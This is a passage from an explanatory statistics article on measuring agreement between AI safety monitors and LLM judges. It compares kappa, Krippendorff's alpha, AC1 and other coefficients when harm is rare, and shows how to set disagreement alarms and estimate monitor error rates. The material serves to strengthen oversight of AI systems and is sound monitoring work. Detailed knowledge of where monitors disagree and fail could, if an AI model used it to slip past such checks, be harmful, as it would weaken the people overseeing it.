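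Do and colleagues attribute the negative kappa values largely to the prevalence paradox, since some kinds of misbehaviour were rare. This explanation fits the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge of whether an agent had used excessive resources, where it agreed with the annotators on 98% of runs but had a kappa of −0.01. Both figures would result if, out of 200 runs, the judge and the annotators each flagged two and never the same one, giving four disagreements.

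DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly the same kappa on the same question, 0.01, but it agreed with the annotators on only 48% of runs. An alarm on disagreements would have sounded 104 times with DeepSeek-V3.2 and four times with the other judge.

Kappa did reveal a weakness elsewhere in the same data. On whether agents had read the files they needed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each agreed with the annotators on 85% of runs, but their kappas were 0.08 and −0.01, little or no better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 96.5%, with a kappa of 0.85. All three judges were compared with the same human labels, so differences in how common the misbehaviour was can't explain the gap.

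### Kappa from a handful of flags

Kappa also becomes unstable when only a few cases carry the rarer label. Erdmann and colleagues cite an example in which two raters judged 100 subjects and changing a single rating moved kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens if both raters flag the same two subjects and one rater then removes one of those flags.

Erdmann and colleagues also simulated 10,000 samples for each of many combinations of prevalence, accuracy and sample size. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's kappa and the average across samples. For two raters with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate who judged 200 cases, it was 0.03 when half the cases were positive and 0.09 at 1% prevalence, where kappa itself is only 0.14. With a 1% false-alarm rate at the same prevalence, kappa is about 0.46 and the standard error was 0.22. At 1% prevalence, a sample of 200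 cases contains two harmful cases on average, and 13% of such samples contain none.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example. Three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed on 84% of trials, but only 10 of their 171 ratings were "community". Kappa was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values. When the same evaluators judged whether each trial was of good quality, the labels were more balanced. Agreement was only a little higher, at 87%, but kappa was 0.74.

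A narrow confidence interval can mislead too. Young and Moody give an interval of −0.10 to −0.06 for RedCode, calculated by repeatedly resampling the 160 prompts. For every prompt, a majority of judges chose "code", so resampling could not show how the judges would handle a prompt that asked only for knowledge.

More data makes the kappa estimate more stable but does not remove the prevalence paradox. With 200,000 cases, the standard error in the two-monitor example would be roughly 0.003, but kappa would still be 0.13.

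### Are the paradoxes a defect?

The dispute over the paradoxes has continued for more than three decades. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2013) criticizes the common agreement coefficients, listing 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities". According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), a growing number of researchers have complained since then, mostly about Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

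The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, rejected the criticism in a 2013 commentary on the "so-called paradoxes". Hoehler defended kappa in 2000, as did Vach in 2005 in *The Dependence of Cohen's Kappa on the Prevalence Does Not Matter*. They mainly argue that a sample with almost no harmful cases gives little evidence about whether raters can recognise harm. Raters who always answered "benign" without looking would agree perfectly on such a sample. A coefficient near zero is therefore right, because the agreement gives no reason to trust the raters on a harmful case.

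The reply fits Young and Moody's lopsided collections well. MalwareBench, RMCBench and RedCode contained no prompts that the majority put under "knowledge", so they couldn't test whether the judges would recognise one. But the same five judges had kappas of 0.66 to 0.91 on the mixed collections, so they could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A kappa near zero can therefore mean either that the raters can't distinguish the categories or that the sample has too few cases of one category to show whether they can. Krippendorff's remedy was to report a measure of how much information the sample contains alongside the coefficient, much as researchers report the statistical power of an experiment.

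However, lack of information can't explain the kappa of 0.13 in the two-monitor example, because its 2,000 harmful cases are ample evidence that each monitor recognises harm. The better defence of the low value is Erdmann and colleagues' interpretation of kappa as a measure of how far labels reflect real differences between cases. When one monitor flags a case, the other agrees only 18% of the time, because most flags are false alarms. If 30% of cases were harmful, it would agree 80% of the time. A low kappa is appropriate if the question is whether a second monitor will back up a flag.

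Part of the dispute is about what "reliability" means. Krippendorff distinguished it from agreement, so raters could agree often without being reliable in his sense. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a rejoinder to Krippendorff, calls this an arbitrary redefinition and points out that he once treated the two terms as synonyms.

### What this means for an alarm

Even if kappa is a sound measure of reliability, a disagreement alarm for a particular case needs an agreement figure for that kind of case, which one kappa for the whole population can't provide. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* makes a similar point about medicine, where doctors want to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis. The article recommends separate agreement figures for positive and negative ratings.

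Kappa is even less suitable for a rate alarm, which should react when a monitor changes. If harm in the two-monitor example doubled from 1% to 2% of cases and neither monitor changed, kappa would rise from 0.13 to 0.23, while the number of disagreements would hardly change.

A rise in harm could also hide a serious decline in the monitors' accuracy. Suppose that harm doubles to 2% of cases while both monitors' false-alarm rates rise from 5% to 9.4%. The two changes offset each other, and kappa stays at 0.13. Disagreements rise from 9.6% of cases to 17.1%, but a team watching only kappa would miss this change.

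Kappa's dependence on prevalence is a serious drawback for an alarm, although its defenders are right that it isn't a mistake in the formula. Erdmann and colleagues advise against kappa when one class is very rare. Where the truth is known, they recommend estimating sensitivity and the false-alarm rate instead. A team can measure these on a test set with plenty of harmful cases and then calculate how much disagreement to expect at 1% prevalence, as long as harm is about as hard to recognise in the test set as in real use.

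## Do Krippendorff's alpha and other coefficients work better when harm is rare?

Krippendorff's alpha does not work better when harm is rare. For two raters and two labels, it is almost identical to Scott's pi, so it is just as low. PABAK, Bangdiwala's B and Gwet's AC1 stay high, but mainly because they reflect agreement on benign cases. For safety monitors, the share of cases flagged by one monitor that the other also flags is simpler and often more useful.

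### How Krippendorff's alpha works

Alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

Kappa can take the same form. Alpha's advantage is that it also works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Suppose three raters grade six cases as harmless (0), a minor problem (1) or a serious problem (2), and rater 2 never gets to case 6:

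| Case | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | missing | 2 |

We then pair up the labels within each case and enter the pairs in a coincidence table. Each pair goes in twice, once in each order, so a 0 and a 1 count both as "0 with 1" and as "1 with 0". To stop cases with many raters from dominating, each entry is divided by the number of labels on the case minus one. Case 3 has six ordered pairs, each worth a half, which puts 1 in the "0 with 0" cell, 1 in "0 with 1" and 1 in "1 with 0". Case 6 has only two ordered pairs, each worth 1. The full table is:

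| | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

The totals match the number of times the raters used each label. The diagonal cells contain the agreements, and the other cells add up to 6, so observed disagreement is 6/17, or 0.353.

Chance disagreement is the probability that two of the 17 labels, drawn at random, differ. They differ in 87 of the 136 possible pairs, which gives 0.640. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.353/0.640 = 0.45.

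Krippendorff's alpha can include case 6 despite its missing label. Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of ratings for every case, so case 6 would have to be dropped. Dropping it would raise alpha to 0.59, because the raters disagreed about that case. Alpha has to leave out a case only when it has a single label, because there is no second label to compare it with.

### Severity scales and multiple labels

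So far, a disagreement between "harmless" and "serious" has counted the same as one between "harmless" and "minor". Alpha can instead weight each disagreement by the distance between the two labels. A common choice is the squared difference, which gives labels one step apart a distance of 1 and labels two steps apart a distance of 4. Observed disagreement is then 12/17, or 0.706, and the average distance between two labels drawn from the bag is 1.632. Alpha rises to 0.57 because most of the raters' disagreements were only one step apart.

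The weights make alpha sensitive to the size of a disagreement. If rater 3 had called case 6 minor instead of serious, the unweighted alpha would still be 0.45, but the weighted one would be 0.76.

Squared differences assume that the step from harmless to minor is as large as the step from minor to serious. If that is doubtful, one can use a version for ordered scales, which measures the distance between two labels by how many of the ratings lie between them. This version also gives 0.57 in this example.

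Some tasks let raters choose several labels, as when Hamdi and colleagues' three models each listed every checking failure they found in a coding attempt. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) extends Fleiss's kappa to such tasks. The method treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and calculates observed and chance agreement for each. It then adds up the gains over chance and divides by the largest total gain possible. A team can also give some labels more weight, so that disagreements about a dangerous failure count for more than disagreements about a trivial one.

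### Why alpha has kappa's problem with rare harm

With two raters, two labels and N cases, alpha differs from Scott's pi only by a small correction for sample size:

alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / 2N

The correction arises because a label drawn from the bag can't be paired with itself. With ten cases and a pi of 0.13, it adds 0.04 to pi. In the two-monitor example, with 200,000 cases, it adds only about 0.000002, so alpha is 0.13, the same as kappa and pi.

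Researchers commonly accept data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.80. The two monitors would fall far short of these thresholds, although each catches 90% of harmful cases. Rating harm on a severity scale doesn't avoid the problem. If nearly every label is "harmless", two labels drawn at random will nearly always match, so a few real disagreements are enough to equal the disagreement expected by chance.

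### PABAK and Bangdiwala's B

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, who proposed the prevalence and bias indices, also proposed a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It fixes chance agreement at one half, as if both labels were equally common and both raters used them equally often. The formula then reduces to:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

For the two monitors this gives 0.81. PABAK avoids the paradoxes because it ignores how often raters use each label. But it is only the disagreement rate on a different scale (1 − 2 × 9.6% ≈ 0.81), so two pairs of monitors with the same disagreement rate always have the same PABAK, even if one pair shares most of its flags and the other shares none.

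Bangdiwala's B is based on a chart with one rectangle for each label. The rectangle's width is the number of times one rater used the label, and its height is the number of times the other rater did. Inside it is a shaded square whose side is the number of cases to which both raters gave that label. B is the shaded share of the rectangles' total area.

In the two-monitor example, the "not flagged" rectangle measures 188,300 by 188,300, and the "flagged" rectangle measures 11,700 by 11,700. Squaring the side lengths exaggerates the imbalance, so the "flagged" rectangle makes up only 0.4% of the total area. B is still 0.90, even though only 3% of the "flagged" rectangle is shaded, compared with 90% of the "not flagged" one.

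Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend B, which Bangdiwala devised, after comparing it with other coefficients on 14 invented tables. One advantage they cite is that B stays close to observed agreement when one label dominates. But one of their tables shows the pair of raters who each answered "no" about five subjects and never about the same one. B is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.89 for that pair, and these high values are misleading if the "no" answers matter. B also has no fixed value for chance agreement. When two raters label at random and use each label half the time, kappa is 0 and B is 0.25.

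### Gwet's AC1 and a different account of chance

Kappa assumes that raters could agree by chance on any case. The statistician Kilem Gwet thought this overstated chance agreement, since raters are sure about most cases and guess only on the rest. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he therefore counts an agreement as chance only if at least one rater was guessing.

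A guess here is the toss of a fair coin. If either rater tosses a coin, the two will agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of cases on which someone guessed. Nobody can observe that share, and Gwet estimates it from how evenly the raters use the labels. If everyone guessed all the time, half the labels would be flags. The further the average flag rate, m, is from one half, the less guessing Gwet assumes:

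estimated share of cases with a guess = 4m(1 − m)

chance agreement = 2m(1 − m)

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two monitors flag 5.85% of cases on average. The estimated share of cases with a guess is 22%, and chance agreement is 11.0%, far below the 89.0% under kappa. AC1 is (0.904 − 0.110) / (1 − 0.110) = 0.89.

AC1's weak point is that it estimates guessing from flag rates. Labels can be evenly split because raters guess or because half the cases really are harmful, and in Gwet's own analysis AC1 is least accurate when the two kinds of case are equally common. When flags are rare, the formula gives a low estimate of guessing, even though a monitor could be flagging at random with a low probability.

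Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make the more basic objection that it is counterintuitive to judge agreement by comparing it with expected disagreement. AC1's formula for chance agreement, 2m(1 − m), is the probability that two raters with the same flag rate would disagree if they labelled cases at random. For the two monitors, AC1 uses 11.0% as chance agreement, the same number that kappa uses as chance disagreement.

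AC1 responds to flag rates in the opposite direction from kappa. For a given level of agreement, AC1 rises as one label becomes rarer, so prevalence affects it too. If harm in the two-monitor example rose from 1% to 30% of cases, AC1 would fall from 0.89 to 0.79, while kappa would rise.

### Positive and negative agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein, who described the paradoxes, suggested giving up on a single number. They proposed one figure for agreement on "yes" and another for agreement on "no". For monitors:

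positive agreement = 2 × cases both flag / (A's flags + B's flags)

negative agreement = 2 × cases neither flags / (A's non-flags + B's non-flags)

The two monitors each flagged 11,700 cases, with 2,115 in common, so positive agreement is 4,230/23,400 = 0.18. Negative agreement is 0.95. Their overall agreement is 90.4% because they agree very well on which cases to leave alone, even though they agree poorly on which to flag.

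Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. Two monitors that each flagged half of all cases at random would have a positive agreement of 0.5. This matters little when flags are rare, because monitors that flag at random will seldom pick the same case. At a flag rate of 5.85%, their positive agreement would be about 0.06.

When two raters flag equally often, correcting positive agreement for chance gives kappa exactly. The two monitors' positive agreement is 0.181, and the level expected by chance is 0.0585, so kappa is (0.181 − 0.0585) / (1 − 0.0585) = 0.13. When flags are rare, the correction is small and kappa is close to positive agreement, so a low kappa mostly means that the monitors rarely flag the same cases.

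If two monitors flag cases at different rates, positive agreement can hide how much the share of flags they have in common differs between them, because it averages the two shares. Suppose one monitor flags 8% of cases and another flags 3%, all of which the first also flags. Positive agreement is 0.55, but the shared cases make up 37.5% of the first monitor's flags and 100% of the second's. It is better to report both shares.

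### How a high AC1 can hide a lack of shared flags

The middle column below gives the results for the two monitors in the example. The other columns keep each monitor's 11,700 flags but reassign them, either at random or so that the two monitors never flag the same case.

| | Flags never coincide | The two monitors | Flags at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 88.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
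| Kappa and alpha | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Bangdiwala's B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Negative agreement | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

AC1 is almost the same for two useful monitors as for two that flag at random or two that never flag the same case. At these flag rates, the monitors can't disagree on more than 11.7% of cases, so AC1 can't fall below 0.87. In a similar example from Vach and Gerke, two raters who each use the rarer label for 10% of cases, and never for the same case, have an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

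On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.76 would be "substantial" agreement. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, because Landis and Koch wrote it for kappa, which is usually lower than AC1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) give the same warning in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

For the five judges in *Code as a Weapon*, AC1 on the RedCode prompts works out at 0.83, or "almost perfect". That label would be misleading, because 37.5% of those prompts did not get a unanimous verdict.

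### Tests against known reliability

Showing that a coefficient is high or low doesn't settle whether it is right. For that, we need raters whose true reliability is known.

Gwet simulated two such raters labelling between 20 and 100 cases, 95% of which were truly positive. The raters guessed on a set share of cases and were right about the rest. When each guessed on 5% of cases, kappa averaged 32–39% below the true reliability, PABAK 4–5% below, and AC1 less than 1% below. When one rater guessed on 20% of cases, kappa was 56–60% below the true reliability and AC1 about 2% below.

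These results are weaker evidence for AC1 than they appear, because Gwet defined true reliability using the same model of coin-tossing raters that AC1 comes from. Vach and Gerke point out that AC1 was therefore bound to come closest to the true value. The simulations do show that AC1 closely approximates reliability as that model defines it.

In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people in 53 cities judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right. They varied the number of possible answers from two to eight, the difference in length from one pixel to eight, and how unevenly the correct answers were distributed. They then built 384 sessions of 100 pairs each by resampling 9,950 pairs of ratings.

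The researchers estimated chance agreement from how often two raters gave the same wrong answer. They designed the bars so that raters would guess only between the two longest. Two guessing raters should therefore agree on the right answer as often as on the wrong one, so the researchers doubled the rate of shared wrong answers to get chance agreement. They counted the remaining agreement as true reliability.

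| | Share of variation in true reliability explained | Average, all sessions | Average, 50–50 split | Average, 99–1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| S (PABAK for any number of labels) | 69% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Kappa, pi and alpha | 31% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Plain percentage agreement, which all the other coefficients were meant to improve on, was the best predictor of true reliability. Kappa, pi and alpha were the worst. They fell by nearly 90% between the even split and the most uneven one, although true reliability stayed the same.

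Difficulty had the largest effect on true chance agreement, which rose from 2% for the easiest comparisons to 38% for the hardest. None of the coefficients reflected this rise, and kappa's estimate of chance agreement fell from 63% to 51%. AC1 and S had their own fault, in that they rose with the number of possible answers even though raters seldom chose the extra ones. AC1 went from 0.47 with two possible answers to 0.66 with eight, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. A team could therefore raise its AC1 by adding labels that raters seldom use.

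The experiment is good evidence that kappa and alpha greatly overestimate how much raters guess. It is weaker evidence that AC1 suits rare harm, because it measures true reliability as a share of all cases. In a session with a 99–1 split, only about one case in 100 is rare, so a rater could miss every rare case and hardly affect the result. Zhao and colleagues also define true agreement generously. They include cases where one rater knows the answer and the other guesses it correctly, which Gwet would call chance agreement.

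We can apply their definition to the two-monitor example. The monitors give the same wrong label to 515 cases (495 benign cases that both flag and 20 harmful ones that both miss). Chance agreement is twice that, or 0.5% of all cases, and true reliability is 0.90. AC1 is almost exactly right at 0.89. But two monitors that never flagged anything would have an even higher reliability of 0.98, because they would agree on every case and be wrong together only on the 2,000 harmful ones. The definition wasn't meant for such monitors, since they aren't guessing, but the example shows that a high overall reliability implies little about catching harm.

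Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that judging bars doesn't represent every kind of rating, and call for more experiments. Their raters also didn't know how common each answer would be, whereas a safety monitor or reviewer may well expect nearly everything to be benign.

### Comparisons on real ratings

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, helped make AC1 popular. Pairs of raters interviewed 67 patients in Thailand for personality disorders. Across 12 diagnoses and four pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0 to 1 and AC1 from 0.75 to 1. The paper concludes that AC1 is superior, partly because it stayed close to percentage agreement.

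In four of the 48 comparisons, kappa was 0 while AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. In each of these, one rater diagnosed the disorder in a single patient and the other diagnosed it in nobody. With only eight or ten patients per pair, a kappa of 0 is weak evidence that the raters were unreliable. The high AC1 values are no evidence that the raters could recognise the disorder, because no pair agreed that any patient had it.

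AC1 has a weighted version for ordered scales, AC2. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared it with other statistics when choosing a model to evaluate AI answers to legal questions at Bloomberg. Six models, all since superseded, gave grades from 1 to 4, and the researchers compared these with human grades. Three of the six illustrate the pattern:

| Judge | Exact agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC2 (squared distances) | Rank correlation |
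|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o's alpha was twice its kappa, probably because alpha, unlike kappa, counted near misses as partial agreement. The rank correlation measures how similarly a judge and the humans ordered the answers, regardless of the grades they gave. Llama 2 matched the human grade on only about a quarter of items, but its ordering was closer to the humans' than Mistral's was. This could happen if Llama 2 were consistently too strict or too lenient, which a new threshold could correct fairly easily.

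Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 over alpha when most grades are the same. Their results don't test that advice, because they had no independent measure of which judge was most reliable. GPT-4o ranked first and the smallest judge, Prometheus 2 7B, ranked last on nearly every statistic, so the choice between alpha and AC2 mattered mainly for the judges in between.

### Which statistic answers which question

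Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more coefficients, which should support the same conclusion. For the two monitors, however, alpha is 0.13 and AC1 is 0.89. Both values are calculated correctly, and they conflict because the coefficients measure different things.

| Question | Statistic | The two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| How often will an alarm on disagreements sound? | Observed disagreement | 9.6% |
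| When one monitor flags a case, how often does the other? | Positive agreement, or each monitor's share if flag rates differ | 0.18 |
| When one monitor passes a case, how often does the other? | Negative agreement | 0.95 |
| How far does disagreement fall below the level for random flags? | Kappa for two fixed raters; alpha for missing labels or severity scales | 0.13 |
| How much do raters agree overall, if they are sure of most cases and toss a coin on the rest? | AC1 | 0.89 |

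The table omits PABAK and B because they add little. PABAK gives the same information as the disagreement rate, and B depends mostly on the more common label.

For two monitors and two labels, it is safest to publish the four counts from which all of these statistics are calculated: cases that both monitors flag, that only A flags, that only B flags, and that neither flags. Free software such as the R package irrCAC can calculate kappa, pi, alpha, AC1 and B from these counts. The counts also show how many flags the statistics are based on. In a sample of 100 cases, each of the two monitors would flag about six, and both would flag about one of the same cases. These are too few flags to estimate positive agreement with any confidence.

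## How much disagreement should be expected on a particular case?

An alarm's baseline for a particular case should be how much working raters would disagree on that case. No agreement coefficient can supply this, because a coefficient describes a whole sample. In the two-monitor example, kappa is 0.13 whether the next case is a cake recipe or a question about nerve agents. Chance disagreement is also the wrong baseline. It is 11.0% of cases in this example, but working monitors disagree on only 9.6%, so an alarm set at chance would sound too late.

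### Expected disagreement on one case

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, before either monitor has labelled it. Monitor A has sensitivity sA and false-alarm rate fA, and monitor B has sB and fB. If their errors are independent given the truth:

expected disagreement = p × [sA(1 − sB) + sB(1 − sA)] + (1 − p) × [fA(1 − fB) + fB(1 − fA)]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly one monitor flags a harmful case, and the second is the same probability for a benign case. For the two monitors, these probabilities are 0.18 and 0.095, so the formula reduces to 0.095 + 0.085p. Expected disagreement is 9.6% when p is 1%, 12% when p is 30%, and 18% when the case is certainly harmful.

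The value of p has to come from something other than the monitors' labels, such as the topic of the request or how often similar accounts have caused harm, because using the labels would count the same evidence twice.

### Excess disagreement in a batch

On a single case, two raters either disagree or they don't, so subtracting an expected 9.6% from the result is not very informative. The subtraction becomes useful over many cases. If d is the expected disagreement on each case, and the cases don't affect one another, then:

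standardised excess = (observed disagreements − sum of d) / √(sum of d(1 − d))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in the count. For 200,000 cases from the two-monitor example, the expected count is 19,170 and the standard deviation is 132. An update that raised one monitor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% would add 1,782 disagreements, a standardised excess of 13.5. In a batch of 1,000 cases, the same fault would add about nine disagreements to an expected 96. That increase is roughly one standard deviation, so it would be easy to miss.

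Summing over cases also allows for a change in the mix. Suppose a team sends the monitors 10,000 cases from suspicious accounts, 30% of them harmful. The monitors should disagree on about 1,205. If the team applied the usual 9.6% instead, it would expect 958 and find a standardised excess of 8.4, although both monitors were working normally. (How large an excess should trigger an alarm also depends on how much ordinary weeks vary.)

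### How each combination of votes changes the odds of harm

A likelihood ratio measures how much a disagreement on a single case should change our estimate of harm. It is the probability of the votes if the case is harmful divided by their probability if it is benign. Multiplying the odds of harm before the votes by this ratio gives the odds after them.

A flag from either monitor in the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and a pass has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105. If the monitors' errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so two flags multiply the odds of harm by 324, while one flag and one pass multiply them by only 1.9.

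Disagreements are more informative when the monitors differ. Keep one monitor as it is and call it the broad monitor. Replace the other with a selective monitor that catches only 60% of harmful cases but flags just 0.1% of benign ones. The expected counts become:

| | Harmful | Benign | Odds of harm multiplied by | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,080 | 10 | 10,800 | 99.1% |
| Only the selective monitor flags | 120 | 188 | 63 | 38.9% |
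| Only the broad monitor flags | 720 | 9,890 | 7.2 | 6.8% |
| Neither flags | 80 | 187,912 | 0.04 | 0.04% |

An alarm that treats all disagreements alike would put these 10,918 cases in one queue, and 7.7% of them are harmful. Sorting the cases by which monitor flagged them gives a separate queue of 308, more than a third of which are harmful. The selective monitor's flag has a likelihood ratio of 600, so it is strong evidence even if the broad monitor passes the case. A flag from the broad monitor alone is also stronger evidence than it was before, because the selective monitor misses 40% of harmful cases and its pass is therefore weak evidence of safety.

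*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance among 14 model judges of feedback on students' code. The judges typically recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. At exactly those rates, an "invalid" vote multiplies the odds that the feedback is invalid by about six, while a "valid" vote multiplies them by only about 0.8. A few "invalid" votes should therefore outweigh a large majority of "valid" ones. The rule that best estimated overall quality rejected an item once four of the 14 judges voted "invalid". It still caught only 30.9% of invalid items, compared with 19.2% for a simple majority.

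Real votes can be much weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give figures for three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, that labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not. Experts had judged 65% of the responses toxic. The likelihood ratios in the last column follow from the two shares:

| Models that flagged | Share of toxic responses | Share of non-toxic responses | Odds of toxicity multiplied by |
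|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2% | 73.1% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 17.7% | 16.3% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 42.0% | 6.3% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 26.2% | 4.3% | 6.1 |

A single flag was almost no evidence of toxicity, and a third flag added nothing to the second. The drop in the likelihood ratio from 6.7 with two flags to 6.1 with three is well within sampling error, since only 15 non-toxic responses got three flags. Based on the models' individual error rates, three flags would have had a likelihood ratio of 68 if the errors had been independent, but the models often made the same mistakes.

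The table counts votes without regard to who cast them. Under the same independence assumption, a lone flag from GPT-4 would multiply the odds of toxicity by 1.9, but a lone flag from Claude-2 would cut them to about a quarter, because the two better models had both judged the response non-toxic. These figures are rough because the assumption fails, but they show why a team should store each rater's vote and not just the total. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the totals were available, so Chen and colleagues could not use the models' separate error rates there.

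### Estimating the rates from labelled cases

With reliable labels, a team can count how many harmful cases and how many benign cases each monitor flagged. The difficulty is finding enough harmful cases. If 1% of cases are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a standard error of more than nine percentage points.

A test set with more harmful cases avoids this problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that rates measured on one set can correct a judge's results on another with a different prevalence, provided the rates themselves stay the same. The correction turns Luo and Gao's formula for the flag rate round:

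prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For either monitor, this gives a prevalence of (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%. When harm is rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change this result a lot. If the team had estimated that rate at 5.5% instead of 5%, it would have calculated a prevalence of 0.4%, and an estimate of 6% would have given a negative prevalence.

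A team can't estimate the monitors' sensitivities and false-alarm rates from the labels on escalated disagreements alone, although it will have many of those labels. In every disagreement, exactly one monitor is right. Each monitor flagged half of the 360 harmful cases and half of the 18,810 benign cases on which they disagreed. Judged on those cases alone, both monitors would appear to have a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, which is no better than chance. The team also needs labels for a random sample of the cases on which the monitors agreed.

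Errors in the estimated rates can add more uncertainty than random variation does. If the team measures both false-alarm rates on 1,000 benign cases, the expected number of disagreements in a batch of 200,000 has a standard error of about 1,700. That is almost as large as the effect of the update that raised one false-alarm rate to 6%. The team would need more than 170,000 labelled benign cases to bring the standard error down to 132, the size of the random variation. Past disagreement rates give a much more precise baseline without any labels, but they include the effects of any fault that was already present.

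### Why two unlabelled raters are not enough

Latent-class models estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers by treating the truth as a hidden variable. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, using anaesthetists' ratings of how fit patients were for surgery. The method can start by taking the majority vote as the truth and calculating each rater's error rates against it. Those error rates then give a better estimate of the truth for each case, with more weight on accurate raters. The two steps alternate until the estimates settle.

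Two raters with two labels produce four counts, only three of which can vary freely once the total is fixed. That is too few for the method to estimate the five unknowns, which are two sensitivities, two false-alarm rates and the prevalence. Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that one population needs at least three raters, which give seven free counts for seven unknowns.

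The two-monitor example shows how serious the shortage is. Both columns below produce exactly the same votes, even though both assume identical monitors with independent errors:

| | Original example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 5% |
| Sensitivity of each monitor | 90% | 42.7% |
| False-alarm rate of each monitor | 5% | 3.9% |
| Cases that both flag | 2,115 | 2,115 |
| Cases that exactly one flags | 19,170 | 19,170 |
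| Share of disagreements that are harmful | 1.9% | 25.5% |
| Harmful cases that neither flags | 20 | 3,282 |

The votes alone therefore can't show whether a disagreement is almost certainly harmless or has a one-in-four chance of being harmful. They do show that the usual rate of disagreement is 9.6%, which is enough for a simple rate alarm.

A second population can supply the missing information. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, applied two tests to two populations with different prevalences. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns and six free counts. Suppose the two monitors also label a group of cases in which 30% are harmful. 24.5% of these cases will be flagged by both monitors. Under the alternative in the table, only 12.6% would be flagged by both, given the same flag rate for each monitor, so we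 can rule out that alternative.

In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) apply Hui and Walter's equations to classifiers on streaming data. The equations have no solution if the two populations have the same prevalence, because the second then adds no information. If there is only one population, Slote and Lee suggest splitting it statistically into two. That seems risky for safety monitors, because the split could easily put simple cases in one group and hard cases in the other, and the monitors would then have different error rates in each. The same problem arises if a team compares ordinary traffic with deliberate attacks.

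### Three radiologists

Walter and Irwig give an example with three raters. Three radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Nobody knew the true diagnoses. The latent-class model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition, and gave these error rates:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
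| Sensitivity | 76.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Probability of disease if only this reader reports it | 27% | 6% | 27% |

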